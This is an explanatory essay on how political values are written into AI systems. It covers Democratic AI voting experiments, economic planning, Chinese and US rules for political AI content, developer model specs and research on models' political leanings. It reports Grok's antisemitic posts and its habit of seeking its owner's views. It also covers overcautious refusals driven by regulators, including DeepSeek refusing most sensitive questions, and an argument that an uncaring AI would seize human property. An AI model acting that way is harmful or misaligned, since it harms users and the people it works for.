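Each rule had a weakness. Under equal shares, players gained by letting others contribute, so contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule encouraged everyone to contribute but preserved the gap between rich and poor. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example loses half of what he contributes, and in the experiment rich players did not increase their contributions, though poor players did.

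To design a fourth rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted. An AI then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these imitations, and the researchers tested it on 2,508 new people. The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed about half their coins. It compensated people for starting with less, as many on the left would like, and penalised free riders, as many on the right would like.

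The AI's rule did not win in the most unequal groups, where it took 47.4 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result not reliably different from a tie. In the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), 61 former players were also trained to divide the fund and paid £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the trained players' rules by 63.3 per cent to 36.7.

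Koster and colleagues overestimated how far their method relieved researchers of the burden of choosing an objective for each problem. They still chose the game, recruited British and American users of two crowdsourcing websites, and decided that a simple majority should prevail, however strongly the losers felt. They acknowledged that such a method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they rejected the idea of "AI government".

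The rich player, the one obvious minority in their game, had an unusual protection because it could withhold its contributions. The researchers trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, and it paid out mainly to the three poor players. Rich players soon stopped contributing, everyone did worse, and 57.2 per cent of people preferred the rule that the AI had developed from human behaviour. Outside the game, a minority with nothing to withhold can't protect itself this way.

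A later team did not use the political philosophies. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the team started from a random rule and repeated the cycle of voting, imitation and retraining about seven times, and that the final rule was more popular than strong rules people had devised.

### Central planning

A designer could also have the AI run a whole economy. Economists were arguing over whether anyone could do this long before computers could attempt it. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that if socialist officials abolished the market in land and machinery, they would have no prices to compare different ways of making something. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It would announce a price and tell factory managers to produce as cheaply as they could, then raise the price if there was a shortage or lower it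 if goods piled up.

Friedrich Hayek thought Lange had overlooked where the planners' information would come from. Knowledge of things like half-empty ships and idle machines is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is out of date by the time it reaches the planners. Prices let people respond to one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. In the 1960s Lange answered that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second.

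The statistician Cosma Shalizi checked that kind of claim in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on Soviet planning. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinguishable products in 1983, and Shalizi generously assumed that a modern computer could find the best plan for that many quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planner must treat the same coat in each place as a separate product. With a thousand places, the planner must set 12 billion quantities.

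Computing time grows much faster than the number of products. For the best general methods, the number of steps rises roughly as *n* to the power 3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities. Multiplying *n* by 1,000 multiplies the time by about 30 billion, so a plan that took one second to compute would take roughly a thousand years. Settling for a slightly worse plan saves very little time. As far as anyone knew, computing only the prices and letting people trade, as Lange had hoped, was no quicker. Shalizi's estimate also assumed that the ten-thousandth towel costs as much to make as the first. Fixed costs, such as the cost of flying an aeroplane whether or not it is full, make the problem far harder.

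A planner could split the economy into parts and optimise each one separately. Shalizi observed that each part would then look very much like a firm, and the mismatches between the parts very much like a market, although the state or the workers could still own the firms.

Some people who expect superintelligent AI defend socialism without claiming that it would be efficient. They propose that the state take over all capital shortly before such an AI exists, then let it run the economy with instructions to give everyone a good and roughly equal life. The AI could use markets wherever they helped. If technology allowed the economy to produce a thousand times today's output, a planner that achieved only 1 per cent of that would still produce ten times as much as the economy does now.

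This is a good answer to Shalizi's calculation, at least if the abundance arrives. It does less to meet the other conditions on his list. The planner needs accurate reports, and people lie to planners. The planner also needs an objective, which means deciding how many bed sheets a coat is worth. Shalizi pointed out that Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who pioneered these methods, avoided that decision by assuming that officials had already fixed the proportions of each good. Abundance makes the choice between sheets and coats less urgent, but some goods, such as houses beside the river, would still be scarce.

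The proposal would also put everyone under a ruler that nobody could remove. Its defenders reply that somebody will have enormous power after superintelligence, and that without such a plan, that power will go to whoever owned the right shares. That is a reason to worry about concentrated ownership, but it doesn't show that giving one machine ownership of everything is safer.

Leaving everything to the market also means choosing an objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that, under ideal conditions, free trade maximises a social welfare function that weights people by what they owned at the start, so those who began with little get little weight. Shalizi, as quoted by a MetaFilter user in *Linear Programming Will Save Us From the Invisible Hand* (2012), described the values of such a system as "that the whims of the rich matter more than the needs of the poor". In economic theory,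 a perfect market can produce any final distribution if society first hands out the right starting shares, so a supporter of markets can be as egalitarian as she likes, provided she specifies what those shares should be.

### Law without shared values

Robin Hanson would require an AI to obey the law rather than specify its objective. His blog post *Prefer Law to Values* compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree, who has few skills to sell, looks for low prices, people she likes and protection from theft. She doesn't ask how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Similarly, Hanson thinks people needn't much care what robots want if the robots respect human property and get what they want by trading. Humans could live comfortably on their investments in a world robots had made rich.

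The proposal requires much less of engineers than a complete account of the good would. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson contrasts it with the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems, and every system they create, will always have benign values. Hanson considers it far easier and safer to enforce contracts, as people have done for centuries.

A drawback of relying on law is that an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them, according to *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a LessWrong post. Hanson could accept this and still prefer law, because a modest goal that engineers can reach may be worth more than an unattainable ideal.

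The proposal faces a bigger problem if the robots have no reason to keep obeying. A commenter on Hanson's post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another LessWrong post, a powerful being would seem to gain from seizing property whenever its value to that being, minus the cost of the theft, exceeds the value of anything the owner could produce with it. Suppose a farm is worth 1,000 to an AI, the owner asks 300 for it, and seizing it would cost 50. An AI that cared only about its own gain would seize the farm.

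Hanson replies that the AIs may need the same law to keep the peace among themselves. If one of them can take a farm because its owner is weak, every AI weaker than another has reason to fear for its own property, so the true cost of the theft may be far more than 50. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which discusses software copies of human minds, notes that everyone else could agree to rob or kill today's retirees. People don't do so, though there are few retirees and many of them no longer work. The LessWrong poster at first doubted that law could protect people from much stronger machines, but partly came round to Hanson's view.

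The comparison with retirees is weaker than it looks. Most workers have elderly relatives and expect to be old themselves, whereas AIs have no prospect of becoming human. Retirees also vote. And a ruling group can protect property among its own members while denying it to outsiders, as slaveholding societies did for centuries. Hanson's best protection against this is to have AIs borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions as humans, so that nobody can easily separate the two groups' claims. This might work if there are many AIs of similar strength, but an AI stronger than all the rest combined would not need a law to protect it from them.

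Even a perfectly obedient AI would need to know what the law required, including whether the engineer's patent counts as property. Courts can settle that if a legislature has passed a patent law, but then the content comes from the legislature. People with no property would have no "retirement income" for the law to protect unless someone gave them a share beforehand.

### What a written objective leaves uncovered

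Legal scholars and economists have long known that contracts leave gaps. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't intend the farmer to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the promise makes no exception for either case.

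Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people write for machines are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. People can't think of everything, and working out each extra case takes time and money. Some things that matter are impossible to describe or verify, such as how hard someone tried to fulfil a contract, and engineers don't know how to train a machine on some goals. People may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

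A gap can do more damage when the rest of the objective is precise. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus in such cases. An AI strongly rewarded for the valley's output has the same incentive to neglect whatever the output figure omits. A designer who cares about those omitted things might do better to reward output weakly, even though she can measure it well.

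When the agent is a person, economists have another remedy, which is to sell them the business they run. An owner bears the consequences of every decision, including those no contract covers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the equivalent for an AI would be to give it people's true utility function, which designers don't know how to write.

Human agreements work anyway because laws and customs fill the gaps in the written terms. Suppose a firm pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and somebody leaves a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round this one because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that gets points only for boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase and may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think an AI will need some way to consult these laws and customs.

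They do not recommend copying one community's norms into the machine, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether the carrier should break the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients and there is no time to go around the vase, almost nobody would object to breaking it. But the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery.

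The same thing could happen in the valley if the AI has orders to maximise income and the best site for a second reservoir is a field where the village buries its dead. The objective doesn't mention graves, so the AI looks to law and custom. The field is sacred by the village's custom, but the town's law allows the council to buy any land it needs. The AI can follow either one, but only after someone with authority over both communities has decided which takes priority.

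## Political requirements that governments and companies have written for AI

Someone with authority over both the town and the village could settle the question of the graves by writing an instruction for the AI. Governments and companies already write political instructions for language models. The Chinese government names values that AI services must uphold, and the US government tells its agencies to buy only models that are ideologically neutral. Developers have their own documents on how a model should handle politics. In each case someone has to turn a few political words into a test or an instruction, and much of the original meaning can be lost.

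### China: twelve values and a bank of questions

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other state bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" (translation published by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt laboratories that develop models without offering them to the public.

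In 2012 the Chinese Communist Party set out twelve core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for the individual. The inclusion of friendliness gives developers something like a legal duty to build an AI that is friendly, but only in the everyday sense. Democracy and justice fit Gallie's description of words whose proper use stays in dispute. The list also does not rank prosperity against equality.

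Article 4 also names content that a service must not produce, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or to break up the country. These prohibitions are easier to test than the values. In February 2024 TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published a document that lists 31 risks. Eight of them come under the heading of violating the core socialist values, and they largely repeat the prohibitions in Article 4. The document sets these hurdles, among others:

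1. The company samples its training text. It may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each of the eight political risks. It puts 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. In a sample of 300, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent.
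4. It writes at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. In a sample of 300, the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect on 1 November 2025.

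The company writes the questions and can mark the answers itself, but the regulator's officials also run tests. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the officials were questioning models about politically sensitive subjects and about President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said it had failed its first audit for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guessing and adjusting. A company that doesn't know why it failed has good reason to make its model more cautious than the standard requires.

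In January 2025 Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI, asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,360 questions on subjects sensitive in China. The model refused about 85 per cent of them, although rewording a question often produced an answer. Promptfoo chose questions that were likely to cause trouble, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses ordinary ones.

Almost none of these requirements concern socialism as an economic programme. The list of values includes equality and prosperity, but the tests mainly check that the model avoids prohibited content, so an engineer could build a compliant model without learning what socialists think about property. If someone in China asked a chatbot whether a dry valley should allot water by price or by need, either answer would probably pass as long as it didn't attack the state.

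The wording also gives little guidance on unforeseen events. If a minister disappears from public view, the company has to decide what its model may say before any official account exists. The safest course is to have the model refuse to discuss the disappearance until there is one. As the Lewises would predict, the model cannot infer the leaders' position before they take one.

### The United States: an order against ideology

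President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. In it, he described "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI. DEI refers to efforts to include groups that an organisation has treated unfairly or overlooked. The order covers only models that federal agencies buy. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to everyone else.

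One of Trump's examples was an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Pope, when users asked for pictures. Google stopped its Gemini model from making images of people in February 2024 after similar complaints. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Like an instruction to be inclusive, an instruction to be neutral doesn't specify what a model should do in every case.

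The order sets two principles for the models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when good evidence is missing or conflicting.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be nonpartisan and must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

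The order's principles can conflict. In its introduction, Trump's description of DEI includes the concept of unconscious bias. Psychologists have studied unconscious bias for decades and disagree about how well their tests predict behaviour. If a federal employee asked a model whether managers discriminate without meaning to, a truthful answer would report the evidence on both sides, but an agency head who took the introduction literally could treat the evidence that they do as dogma.

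The exception for judgments that the user can find out about is also hard to interpret. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Suppose a company uses one to tell its model to favour trade unions in every answer, and publishes the prompt. The company could argue that it complies, because the order directs the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as system prompts. On that reading, the order forbids only hidden partisanship, yet the same principle begins by requiring a nonpartisan tool.

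Critics raised such difficulties within hours. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, called the requirement "an impossible standard" in FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models in new Trump plan* (2025). Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics expected federal purchasing to also influence products sold outside government, especially those of small firms that depend on government buyers.

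### How the wording changed on its way into contracts

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the order. It issued its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. The memorandum repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

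Unlike China's standard, which sets pass rates, OMB's memorandum mostly requires documentation. A vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, system prompts and content filters, and request the results of the vendor's own bias tests.

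One such test that OMB suggests uses prompt pairs. A tester writes two requests that differ only in political direction, such as "Argue that the farms should keep their old water rights" and "Argue that the town should take over the farms' old water rights". If the model writes a persuasive page for the farms and a short, hedged paragraph for the town, the tester has found a slant. The method works less well for factual claims. If one of two opposing claims is false, a truthful model should treat them differently, and a tester who expects matching answers will count its accuracy as bias. OMB sets no pass mark, so each agency must decide how large a difference is acceptable. Hickok (2026) objected in *Lawfare* that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

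In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, turned the principles into a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause named DEI again and dropped the exception for judgments that the user requests or can see. It also gave the government the right to test a system for "unsolicited ideological content" without telling the vendor the questions.

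Another part of the draft barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. If a federal employee asks for a speech attacking a tax bill, the vendor may not let the model refuse on policy grounds, but it also may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in the model's output. A sensible official would attribute the judgment in the speech to the employee, not the vendor. The exception in the executive order had made that clear, but the draft clause did not.

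GSA published a revised version in June that kept the principles. A coalition including the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that the revision did not explain how to apply or measure terms such as "objectivity", and that officials could misuse them politically. GSA issued its final clause on 28 September 2026. The clause replaced all the principles with a duty to use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective, according to the law-firm analysis *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), on Mondaq.

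| Text | Rule on ideology | Exception for slant the user requests or can see |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No slant towards "dogmas such as DEI", no built-in partisan judgments | Yes |
| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Yes |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same, naming DEI again | No |
| GSA final clause, September 2026 | No ban on partisan judgments | Not needed |

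The final clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that the government may suspend a model at any time. In another FedScoop article, *'Hallelujah'*, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with a vendor.

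Her worry is reasonable, because the vendor can't see the test. If a model mentions climate change when an official asks about flood defences, testers may disagree about whether that is necessary background or unsolicited ideology. The vendor would learn which view prevailed only when the agency complained.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 but did not repeal the executive order, and the Pentagon took the opposite approach that same month. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the department's head of contracting policy had sent purchasing officials guidance supporting both principles. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, the guidance describes compliance as mandatory and supplies standard contract wording, which officials may adapt to each purchase. A contractor has 15 business days to respond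 to a written notice from the department about an AI answer that seems to break the principles. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reported in November that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly, which might deter smaller firms.

By late 2026, a company selling the same model to two parts of the government could face a ban on ideological slant in one contract and only a duty to try to be accurate in the other, even though both contracts would implement the same executive order.

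### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers had written political provisions for their models before the order, and these provisions have to cover many more situations than a purchasing officer does. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. It added several provisions on politics in February 2025 and kept them in the December 2025 version. Under these provisions, the model should have no agenda of its own. By default, it should answer from an objective point of view, describe the significant opinions fairly, and give each as much attention as its support in reliable sources warrants.

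OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality for basic human rights. If a user asks whether slavery is ever acceptable, the model should say that it is wrong rather than survey opinions on both sides. Few people today would object, but a designer who asked only for neutrality in 1850 might have got a model that surveyed both sides, because slavery was then among the most disputed questions in American politics. OpenAI therefore has to decide which moral questions are settled, as well as how to treat the open ones.

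A business that builds a product on OpenAI's model can change the default. It can, for example, tell the model to always argue for stricter gun control, but it can't have the model claim to be objective while leaving out one side. Both this rule and the exception in the US order treat a slant that the user can see as less serious than a hidden one.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. The company wants people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair. It wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and prefer neutral words to loaded ones. Like a doctor or bank clerk, Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It should also stay accurate when the facts are politically unwelcome. Anthropic has published measurements of how even-handed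 its models are.

Claude or OpenAI's model has to apply these provisions itself each time someone asks a question, whereas a Chinese company can look up whether the question is in its refusal bank. The model has to work out whether a question is mainly about facts or mainly about values. "Did this tax cut raise government revenue?" is a factual question, but economists may disagree about what revenue would have been without the cut. "Was the tax cut fair?" adds a dispute about values. "Did the tax cut work?" may mean either, and the model has to guess which, because the meaning determines how much balance the answer needs.

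Sometimes there is no neutral word. Opponents of abortion may say "unborn child" where supporters of abortion rights say "fetus". A doctor would probably use "fetus", but that doesn't make the word neutral to someone who thinks it hides the moral question. The model could use each side's word when describing that side's argument, but it would still need a word for its own sentences.

Anthropic's constitution also goes beyond even-handedness by forbidding Claude to help anyone seize power illegitimately. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they acted openly. A liberal, a conservative and a social democrat could all accept these criteria, but an absolute monarchist, or a revolutionary who thinks the courts serve the rich, could not. Anthropic has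 taken a side in that dispute with good reason, because an AI that was neutral about coups could help people carry them out.

### Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk founded xAI partly because he thought other companies were training their models to be politically correct, and he promised a model that would seek the truth. xAI's chatbot, Grok, publicly answers questions from users of the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts, so outsiders could see when the wording changed.

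On 6 July xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. Grok should assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and it should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness from the prompt and stopped Grok from replying to users in text.

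Many observers blamed that line, but xAI gave a different account on 12 July. It said that an update late on 7 July had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions were to speak plainly without fear of offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply engagingly, as a human would. xAI said it had identified these lines by experiment as the reason Grok echoed extremist posts when it should have put its other instructions first.

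The timing fits xAI's account, since the posts began after the update and stopped soon after the company intervened. But the new 6 July lines were in the prompt at the same time, and xAI did not publish its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed. Either way, someone wrote a short instruction about tone and got political content they had not asked for. The 6 July line even required evidence, and no evidence supports praising Hitler. A plausible explanation is that Grok learned from text in which people who boast of being politically incorrect often go on to say bigoted things.

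xAI released a new version, Grok 4, on 9 July. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a subject such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for the company's or Musk's view to match. The company then added an instruction that Grok's answers should come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Nobody had told Grok to share its owner's politics. It had filled a gap in its instructions with the most obvious authority.

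In August 2025 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and several allied organisations asked the US Office of Management and Budget to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that its record violated the executive order against "woke" AI. Grok's owner had set out to build the opposite of a "woke" chatbot. The government later made Grok available to agencies.

### Prescribing an outlook or requiring neutrality

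China's regulators prescribe an outlook and the US order requires neutrality, but both governments found it easier to describe what they did not want than what they wanted. Both also rely on companies to do much of the testing and leave officials considerable freedom to interpret the requirements.

A company that must follow a prescribed political outlook can check its model against published positions. If the question concerns Taiwan, for example, a tester can compare the model's reply with the Chinese government's stated position. A requirement to be neutral provides no such text, so the tester has to decide which opinions deserve a hearing, and the midpoint between them varies by country and year. A proposal for publicly funded healthcare is ordinary in Britain and divisive in the United States, so a model that treats it as equally controversial in both places will seem slanted in one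 of them.

Despite this convenience, prescription is worse for users than a neutrality rule. Someone who asks DeepSeek's model about a forbidden subject may learn nothing and may not realise that anything was withheld. Under a neutrality rule, the same person should at least hear that other people disagree. The penalties also differ. A company that breaks the Chinese rules can lose its right to serve the public, while an American company that fails a federal neutrality test loses a government customer but can still sell the same model to everyone else.

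Each strategy also leads to a different mistake. A Chinese company that fears the regulator will make its model refuse too many requests. An American vendor that fears a complaint about bias may have its model present a well-established finding as one opinion among several. The truth-seeking principle should prevent that, but only if the person reading the complaint knows the subject.

### Whether neutrality is possible

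The US order assumes that a developer could build a neutral model and that some have chosen not to. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) rejects this assumption. It takes philosophers' arguments about whether a state can be neutral and applies them to AI developers.

Fisher and colleagues argue that some kind of position is unavoidable on every political topic. A model that explains why people are poor has to mention wages, schools, family breakdown or discrimination in some order and at some length. Silence can also favour a side, as when a model refuses to discuss a corruption scandal a week before an election and the politician at the centre of it benefits. Fisher and colleagues add that it is often impossible to evaluate whether a model is neutral, and that biases in training text and human ratings, which are sometimes deliberate, are a technical obstacle to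 neutrality.

Neutrality may also be a political position. An AI that describes Catholicism, Islam and atheism as three reasonable choices treats religion as a private matter on which citizens may differ. Many liberals think a public institution should behave this way, but a believer who thinks one faith is true and should guide the law will see it as the liberal view of religion presented as neutral.

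John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A teacher who marks every essay by the same standard is neutral in aim, even if one party's supporters get worse marks. Rawls thought that no government could be neutral in effect, because any set of institutions will help some ways of life gain followers and cause others to lose them. A chatbot with millions of users can't be neutral in effect either. If it accurately reports that a candidate has a criminal conviction, it harms that candidate's campaign. The US order sets a rule about aim, because it bans judgments that developers "intentionally" build in. But prompt pairs measure only what the model does, so an agency can find a slant without learning whether anyone intended it.

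Fisher and colleagues still think that approximating neutrality can be practical and valuable, depending on the context, and they describe several ways to do it. A model can refuse a question, present a range of reasonable views, or tell the user that its answer leans one way. A developer can disclose how it trained the system. Across the market, people could choose among models with different outlooks, even if no single model was neutral.

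Approximate political neutrality can be worth having. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests for help with a left-wing argument and 100 matching requests for a right-wing one. The first model helps with 95 of the left-wing requests and 92 of the right-wing ones, and the second helps with 95 and 40. Neither is perfectly neutral, and people may disagree about whether some of the pairs match. A right-wing student would still have good reason to prefer the first model, and the impossibility of perfect neutrality would not justify giving her the second.

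The reply is strongest where people disagree about values but roughly agree on which opinions deserve consideration. It is weaker without that agreement, because whoever sets the range of "reasonable" views decides most of the outcome. Including only the positions of the two largest parties leaves out socialists and libertarians, while including every position that anyone holds requires the model to present racist views. Developers can choose the range more carefully, for example by publishing it and letting people challenge it, but they can't avoid the choice by promising to be neutral.

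The methods also suit some AI systems better than others. A resident who wants advice on the water dispute can read three points of view, or ask three chatbots with different politics. The AI that controls the reservoir can disclose its reasons, and the council can make it apply the same rule to every district. But it has to release a particular amount of water each day, so it can't present several allocations and let each resident choose one.

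## What training on a political outlook does to a model

A developer who can't write down how an AI should divide scarce water could train it on examples instead. She could fine-tune a language model (train a finished model a little further) on a few hundred answers that a socialist or a free-market liberal would give. The model may then answer new questions much as an adherent would. Before letting it control the water supply, she would want to know whether it would apply that outlook when dividing water or had only learned to answer questions about politics that way.

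### Political tests and the wording of the question

Many researchers have given models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

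Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, and found that ten had pushed the models to choose one of the four answers. In January 2024 they gave the test to ten models. When the prompt listed the four answers but did not require the model to choose one, three of the four GPT models never chose, and the fourth chose once. The most compliant model chose 76 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that did not choose an answer, the model said in 95 that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt made some models choose and made others stop answering.

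GPT-3.5's answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten prompts with the same meaning, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but moved farther than the distance between the test website's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

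Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked two models to write freely, for example in a blog post, while still taking a clear side. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement, so part of the change may come from a habit of disagreeing in free text rather than from politics. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to the setting they tested.

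Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came to a very different conclusion. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to the United States introducing a carbon tax, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers put each question in both orders, repeated it, and then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices. In their method, each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², and the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

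Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If a carbon tax has an average of 1, a kayak has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the model should choose the tax about 84 per cent of the time.

The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. Their scores correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held out from the fitting, and 92 per cent of the held-out choices between political policies.

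Mazeika and colleagues also scored models on 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had another language model imitate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and scored those too. The simulated politicians differed mainly along a left-right axis. Most of the language models clustered together, which Mazeika and colleagues saw as consistent with earlier reports that models lean left.

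These findings can be reconciled. Suppose a model prefers free school meals to a tax cut 80 per cent of the time with one wording and 40 per cent with another. The average is 60 per cent, so free school meals rank higher, and the ranking as a whole may be consistent. But a user who meets only the second wording will usually get the opposite answer. Forcing a choice also prevents models from describing both sides, as many did when Röttger and colleagues questioned them. Models seem to have political tendencies that show up over many questions but don't reliably determine the answer to any one of them.

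*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) is similarly cautious. It defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent way to compare models, because other questionnaires put them on the same side. But it treats the results as positions on that test, not as evidence of how a model reasons about politics when it isn't choosing among four answers.

Mazeika and colleagues based some of their most startling conclusions on the size of the gaps between scores. They calculated, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A ranking alone cannot support that figure, because it gives the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such distances are consistent when a model estimates what somebody else wants. If a model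 estimates that a farmer would pay £300 for a tank of water and £100 for a load of animal feed, it should also estimate that he would need £200 to accept the feed in place of the water. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. They did not study the models' own choices, but their result is a reason to trust the order of such scores more than the exchange rates calculated from them.

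A designer therefore can't certify a model as socialist by giving it a questionnaire. She would learn more by asking it about water, in as many wordings as the townspeople are likely to use.

### From one issue to the rest

Fine-tuning can change a model's political answers. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including race, immigration and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers from one side on one subject, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then classified the models' new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1).

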